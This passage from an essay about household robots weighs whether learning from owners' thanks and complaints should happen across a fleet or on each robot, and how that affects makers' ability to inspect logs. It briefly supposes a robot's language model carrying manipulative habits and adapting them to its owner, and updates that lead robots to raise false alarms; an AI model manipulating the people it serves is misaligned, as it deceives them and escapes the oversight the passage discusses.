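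Feedback becomes scarce again only if the woman's reactions change only her own robot and the updates she receives contain nothing learned from other owners' reactions. A maker could still train the towel-folding model on data from every home while keeping thanks and complaints on each robot. The robots would improve more slowly at things like choosing when to give a reminder, but Patel and Chernova's system learned useful preferences from only 40 pieces of feedback per person.

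Even then, a language model might have arrived with manipulative habits, and NEO could adapt to the woman using what it remembers about her. Local learning would also make the results harder to inspect. A maker with logs from 10,000 homes can find out within weeks whether an update has made its robots raise more false alarms, using the same statistics that would let the robots learn to raise them. If each robot learns privately and keeps its logs at home, the woman may be the only person who could notice, and she has just one robot to judge by.
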